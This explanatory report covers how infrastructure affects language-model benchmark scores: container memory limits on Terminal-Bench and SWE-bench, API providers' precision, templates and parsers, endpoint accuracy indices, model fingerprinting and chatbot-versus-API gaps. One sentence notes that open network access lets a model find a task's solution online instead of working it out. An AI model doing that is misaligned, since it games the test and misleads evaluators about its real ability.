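On a question-and-answer benchmark, the evaluator's computer only passes text back and forth, but on an agentic benchmark the model installs software and runs programs on that computer, so a sound approach can fail for lack of memory. Anthropic discovered this while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the containers.

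Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains the cause. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the resources it reserves for a container and another for the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use ended the attempt. The company that hosted the official runs let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

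In February 2026 Anthropic reported running the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource levels, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit, a statistically significant difference.

Raising the resource limit from the strict setting to three times the recommended level cut the share of attempts that ended in a container fault from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores rose only within the range of noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut faults by a further 1.6 percentage points but raised scores by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of that gain. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing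 many Python packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other AI models write the necessary mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

A generous limit therefore favours models that rely on heavy tools, while a tight one favours models that use fewer resources. Anthropic considers both worth testing but argues that a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the limit. It recommends setting the shutdown limit high enough above the reserved amount to prevent accidental crashes, but low enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both criteria.

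The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that quintupling the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Its researchers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the API responded more slowly when it was busy, but they did not measure this formally. They advise readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know the test setups matched.

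Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since changed the benchmark twice in response to such problems. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 tasks. In eight of them, at least one valid approach could not finish reliably with the resources provided. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 12.1% higher on the new version, but the release also corrected faulty instructions and outdated software, so resources were not the only reason.

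For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method by first running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. It also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Timeouts and errors were less common than in version 3.0, and the remaining errors were mostly model refusals and replies that exceeded the token limit. The maintainers now treat any change to a task's resources as a new version of the benchmark, which requires everyone to rerun the models.

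Leaving out tasks that do not work on an evaluator's machines affects scores much less. If a model failed all 16 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Epoch AI omits and solved every other one, the omission would raise its score by 3.2 points. That case is unrealistic, because Epoch AI reports that models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in the benchmark's official runs. Later Anthropic releases used all 500 tasks.

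Open network access can inflate scores too, because a model may find the solution online instead of working it out.

### Epoch AI's new setup for SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, Epoch overhauled its SWE-bench Verified runs with a new scaffold, containers and token limits. The same models then scored higher, so the old setup had understated what they could do. Epoch's changelog does not give the scores before and after or separate the effects of these changes. Models reach the new token limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. The current scaffold provides editing tools in the formats that Anthropic and OpenAI use, which other developers often adopt.

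In another independent run from the same month, a simple, standard setup came close to a developer's own result. Willison (2026) reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that the benchmark's maintainers tested current models with mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for that model, a score OpenAI gave as the best on the benchmark at the time. The gap of 4.1 points is about 1.6 times its standard error if the scores are treated as separate measurements, so chance could account for it.

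## API providers

Twenty-four providers sell access to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through 28 endpoints, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. All of them start from the same published weights (the model's parameters), but each decides how to run them. Those decisions can lower a score even if the evaluator's prompt, scaffold and settings stay the same.

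### From weights to an answer

A provider first loads the model's parameters onto its processors at a chosen numerical precision. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, which take up about 1.6 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each and 0.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Reducing the precision, called quantization, saves memory but rounds the parameters. The rounding can change which token the model picks, and this is more likely to happen at some point in a long answer. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives a 4-bit format as the native one for much of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so 4 bits is not necessarily a compromise. But heavy compression can make a model much less accurate. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, described a test of gpt-oss-120b on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The model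 scored 93.3% at six providers and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models.

Inference software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, runs the model and applies the customer's settings. An outdated version can ignore a setting without warning. In the AIME test, the model scored 80% on Microsoft's Azure because Azure's old copy of vLLM ran every request at medium reasoning effort, although the testers had asked for high. After Microsoft fixed the fault, the score rose to 93.3%.

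A conversation reaches the provider as a list of messages, but a language model takes a single stream of text as input. The chat template, which comes with the model, turns the list into text and adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. If the markers are wrong, the text is in a format that wasn't used in training, and the model may answer badly or not at all.

Providers also cap the length of replies and of whole conversations. If a reasoning model reaches a cap before it answers, the evaluator marks the question wrong. To call a tool, a model writes the request as text in its own format, and a parser at the provider converts that text into a structured tool call. If the parser fails, the scaffold never runs the tool. This has no effect on GPQA-Diamond but can greatly lower a score on an agentic benchmark.

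### Epoch's provider experiment

Epoch AI tested how much the provider affects scores by running open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through many providers and keeping everything else the same. The models were gpt-oss-120b (at all three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Each score was an average of four runs. Epoch also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, in which the model being tested acts as a customer service agent and a second model plays the customer.

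Every model's score varied with the provider, some more than others. Four runs of 198 questions give 792 answers, so at a score near 75% the run-to-run standard error of a provider's average is at most √(0.1875 / 792), or 1.5 points. If two providers chosen in advance differ by more than about four points, chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch also found specific faults:

| Fault | Providers affected |
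|---|---|
| Rate-limit errors (refusals to accept more requests), especially for GLM-4.6 | Fireworks, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty or cut-off replies, although the model had not reached the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks |
| Lower token limit than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
| Token limit too low for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens on this benchmark | Novita, SiliconFlow, Cerebras |
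| Same results at all three levels of reasoning effort for gpt-oss-120b | Amazon Bedrock |

A few replies also ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Epoch left a provider out of a test if the provider's token limit was too low for the model.

Providers were not responsible for all of these faults. Amazon Bedrock ran gpt-oss-120b at the wrong effort because OpenRouter did not pass the setting on correctly, and the problems with Fireworks occurred on requests sent through OpenRouter. OpenRouter, which paid for the credits, is therefore also a possible source of error.

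The experiment probably overstates how much providers distort Epoch's published scores, because Epoch normally repeats failed requests for its public results until no errors remain. In the experiment, Epoch's software tried each question up to three times after an error and then counted it as wrong. If a model would score 75% and 8% of its questions end in errors at random, its score falls to 69% even though its answers are no worse. Cut-off replies are harder to correct, because an evaluator may not notice them and they tend to affect the questions that need the most reasoning.

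Apart from these errors, Epoch found that providers served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably less well than the established Qwen3. It attributes this to bugs that come with a new release and disappear over time. Independent evaluators want to publish scores soon after a release, which is when the endpoints are least reliable. They could use the developer's own API instead, but it often gives weaker guarantees of data security, which is a drawback for benchmarks whose questions must stay secret.

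### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and providers, launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026 because comparing providers with one another does not show what a model would score if it were served correctly. For each model, the company hosts the official weights itself at the developer's recommended precision and settings, and publishes the configuration. The index gives each endpoint's score as a percentage of the self-hosted model's score, so 100% means that the two match.

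The index combines three tests, each sensitive to different faults:

- **Tool calling:** 500 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, run three times. Faulty parsers and limits on tools lower this score.
- **Hard reasoning:** 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions, run ten times. Short output limits, reduced reasoning effort and low precision matter most here.
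- **Long documents:** 25 questions that each come with about 100,000 tokens of text. Some endpoints cut off the text or return nothing.

If T, R and L are an endpoint's scores on the three tests, and T₀, R₀ and L₀ are those of the reference, then

Index = 100 × (T/T₀ + R/R₀ + L/L₀) / 3

Suppose the reference scores 40% on tool calling, 30% on reasoning and 60% on long documents, while an endpoint scores 36%, 15% and 57%. The ratios are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.95, and the index, their average, is 78%. Dividing the endpoint's average score (36%) by the reference's (43.3%) would give 83%. The index is lower because losing half the correct answers on a hard test reduces it as much as losing half on an easy one.

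Artificial Analysis calculates a 95% confidence interval from the variation between repeats for both the endpoint and the reference. If the three ratios in the example had margins of error of 6, 6 and 3 percentage points, the margin on their average would be √(6² + 6² + 3²) / 3, or 3 points. The interval would run from about 75% to 81%, well below 100%. An endpoint counts as at parity if its interval includes 100%, which means only that the test found no difference. In November 2026, version 1.1 raised the number of repeats on the long-document test from 10 to 25, making small losses easier to detect, and corrected the answers to two questions.

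Artificial Analysis has separate pages for GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gpt-oss-120b results come from version 1.1 of the index and the others from version 1.0.

| Model | Endpoints with a score | Range (% of reference) | Endpoints below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 73–100 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 78–104 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 97–107 | 0 |

For GLM-5.2, output limits lowered scores the most. At the most restrictive endpoints, the model ran out of tokens while it was still reasoning and scored half the reference or less on Humanity's Last Exam. An endpoint that scored half the reference on that test and matched it on the others would still have an index of 83%, so the average can hide a severe fault. The gpt-oss-120b endpoints differed in tool calling. At launch, some scored 22% on the tool-calling test, while the reference scored 37%. Some endpoints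 also produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested effort. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it.

These results complicate Epoch's finding about newer models. In November 2026, more than a year after gpt-oss-120b was released, its endpoints still varied far more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's had four months after release. Advertised precision also predicts accuracy poorly. DeepInfra and Nebius both offered GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, but DeepInfra scored 73% and Nebius 100%.

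The percentages do not apply directly to other benchmarks, because Artificial Analysis chose subsets of tasks that separate good endpoints from bad ones. An endpoint that loses 20% on the index could lose much less on an easy set of short questions.

### How a software fault can ruin tool calls

Moonshot publishes a test of 4,000 requests that checks whether a host handles Kimi K2's tool calls correctly. On this test, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and none in the wrong format. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the same model with vLLM and got only 218 valid calls. The engineer traced the failures to three faults in how the template and the software worked together, rather than to the weights.

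The most damaging problem involved a parameter that tells the chat template to end the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passed on only parameters that the template's code explicitly declared. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all argument, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model often continued the text instead of answering or calling a tool.

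Another fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. When a message contained no text, vLLM converted the empty string into a list, and Kimi's template inserted the code for that list into the prompt. The parser also discarded some valid calls because it split each call's label at a full stop. This worked for labels such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2" when similar labels appeared earlier in the conversation.

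After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model tried to use tools that had appeared earlier in a conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of an unavailable tool. The API also rewrites old labels into the expected format. A developer's API can therefore score higher than the published weights run on standard software, even if neither has a bug. The comparison with DeepSeek's own endpoint may reflect similar additions, though nobody has shown this.

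Moonshot created the test because Kimi K2 performed differently across providers and customers had no easy way to check. In Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company says it wants customers to choose providers on performance as well as on price and speed. Its successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, has six parts:

- A preliminary check tests whether the endpoint enforces the required sampling settings, which Moonshot had found to be a common cause of odd scores. An endpoint must pass before the other tests begin.
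- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images, catches basic faults in image handling.
- MMMU Pro uses more varied images to test how the provider prepares them for the model.
- AIME 2025 requires long answers, which expose low precision and memory faults that short tests miss.
- The tool-call test measures how often the model calls a tool when it should, and whether the call has a valid format.
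- SWE-bench tests the whole system on programming tasks.

The complete set of tests takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also lets providers test a model before its release and plans to keep a public ranking of their results. Moonshot has an interest in the ranking because it sells access to the same models as the providers it grades. Others can repeat most of the tests, but not the SWE-bench part, which Moonshot has not released.

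### Whether an endpoint serves the right model

A low score could also mean that a provider is running a different model from the one it advertises. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Many models give the same popular answers, but each also has unusual ones that it tends to repeat. Parikh first recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer. A new set of answers then gets a score for every model m:

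score(m) = Σ log[ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V) ]

The sum runs over the new answers. For each one, n is the number of times model m gave that answer before, N is the number of answers recorded from m to that question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The 0.1 prevents answers the model has never given from having zero probability. Suppose one model said "petrichor" six times out of eight, another said it none of eight times, and V is 20. The fractions are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a single "petrichor" is 61 times as likely to come from the first model as from the second. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time.

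In October 2026 Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. One of the other four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was Google's Gemma 4. Two of three replies identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token counts billed for three test messages matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider said it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the provider on the day of the audit, four of ten requests for Llama 4 Maverick went to this endpoint. An evaluator who did the same could have published a Llama 4 Maverick score that came partly from Gemma 4.

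An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 behaved like that model with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not determine what the remaining two endpoints were serving. One of them was the developer's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2.

Substitution therefore seems rare, but an endpoint can serve the right model and still behave differently. Of the 92 endpoints that matched, 18 gave answers that differed significantly from those of the same model's other providers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reasoned on nearly every request at 11 of its 15 endpoints and on no requests at three. Some providers also seem to add their own text before the customer's message. Nineteen endpoints billed for more input tokens than others serving the same model, and 15 of those still matched the model they claimed to serve. The method identifies models but does not measure the quality of their answers, so it cannot show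 how these differences affect benchmark scores.

### Request formats and chatbots

A closed model's score can also depend on which API format the evaluator uses, since developers often offer several for the same model. Most providers accept OpenAI's older format, Chat Completions, so an evaluator can test many models with the same code. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between its own format and Chat Completions. A likely reason is that the newer formats can carry a model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next, while a scaffold built for Chat Completions may discard it.

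Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that an endpoint that nominally supports a format may still reject some parameters, return the wrong error code or send an empty error message. A scaffold that cannot distinguish a temporary fault from an invalid request may stop when it should retry.

Most people use closed models through chatbots, which add instructions and software that the API does not. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching models on the developers' APIs. They used nine benchmarks and ran each question five times. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The average gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash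 Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chatbot.

The ranking of the systems also changed, mostly where their scores were close. The correlation between the API and chatbot rankings was only 0.11 on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a harder knowledge test on which scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

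The researchers then tried to reproduce the chatbots' results through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts reduced the average absolute gap between the chatbots and the API only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature and top-p did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning did so in only one of eight. The remaining gap may come from software that outsiders cannot inspect or from the chatbots running slightly different versions of the models. The researchers turned off web search and other tools, or in Gemini's case told it not to search, so the results do not show how accurate the chatbots are in ordinary use.
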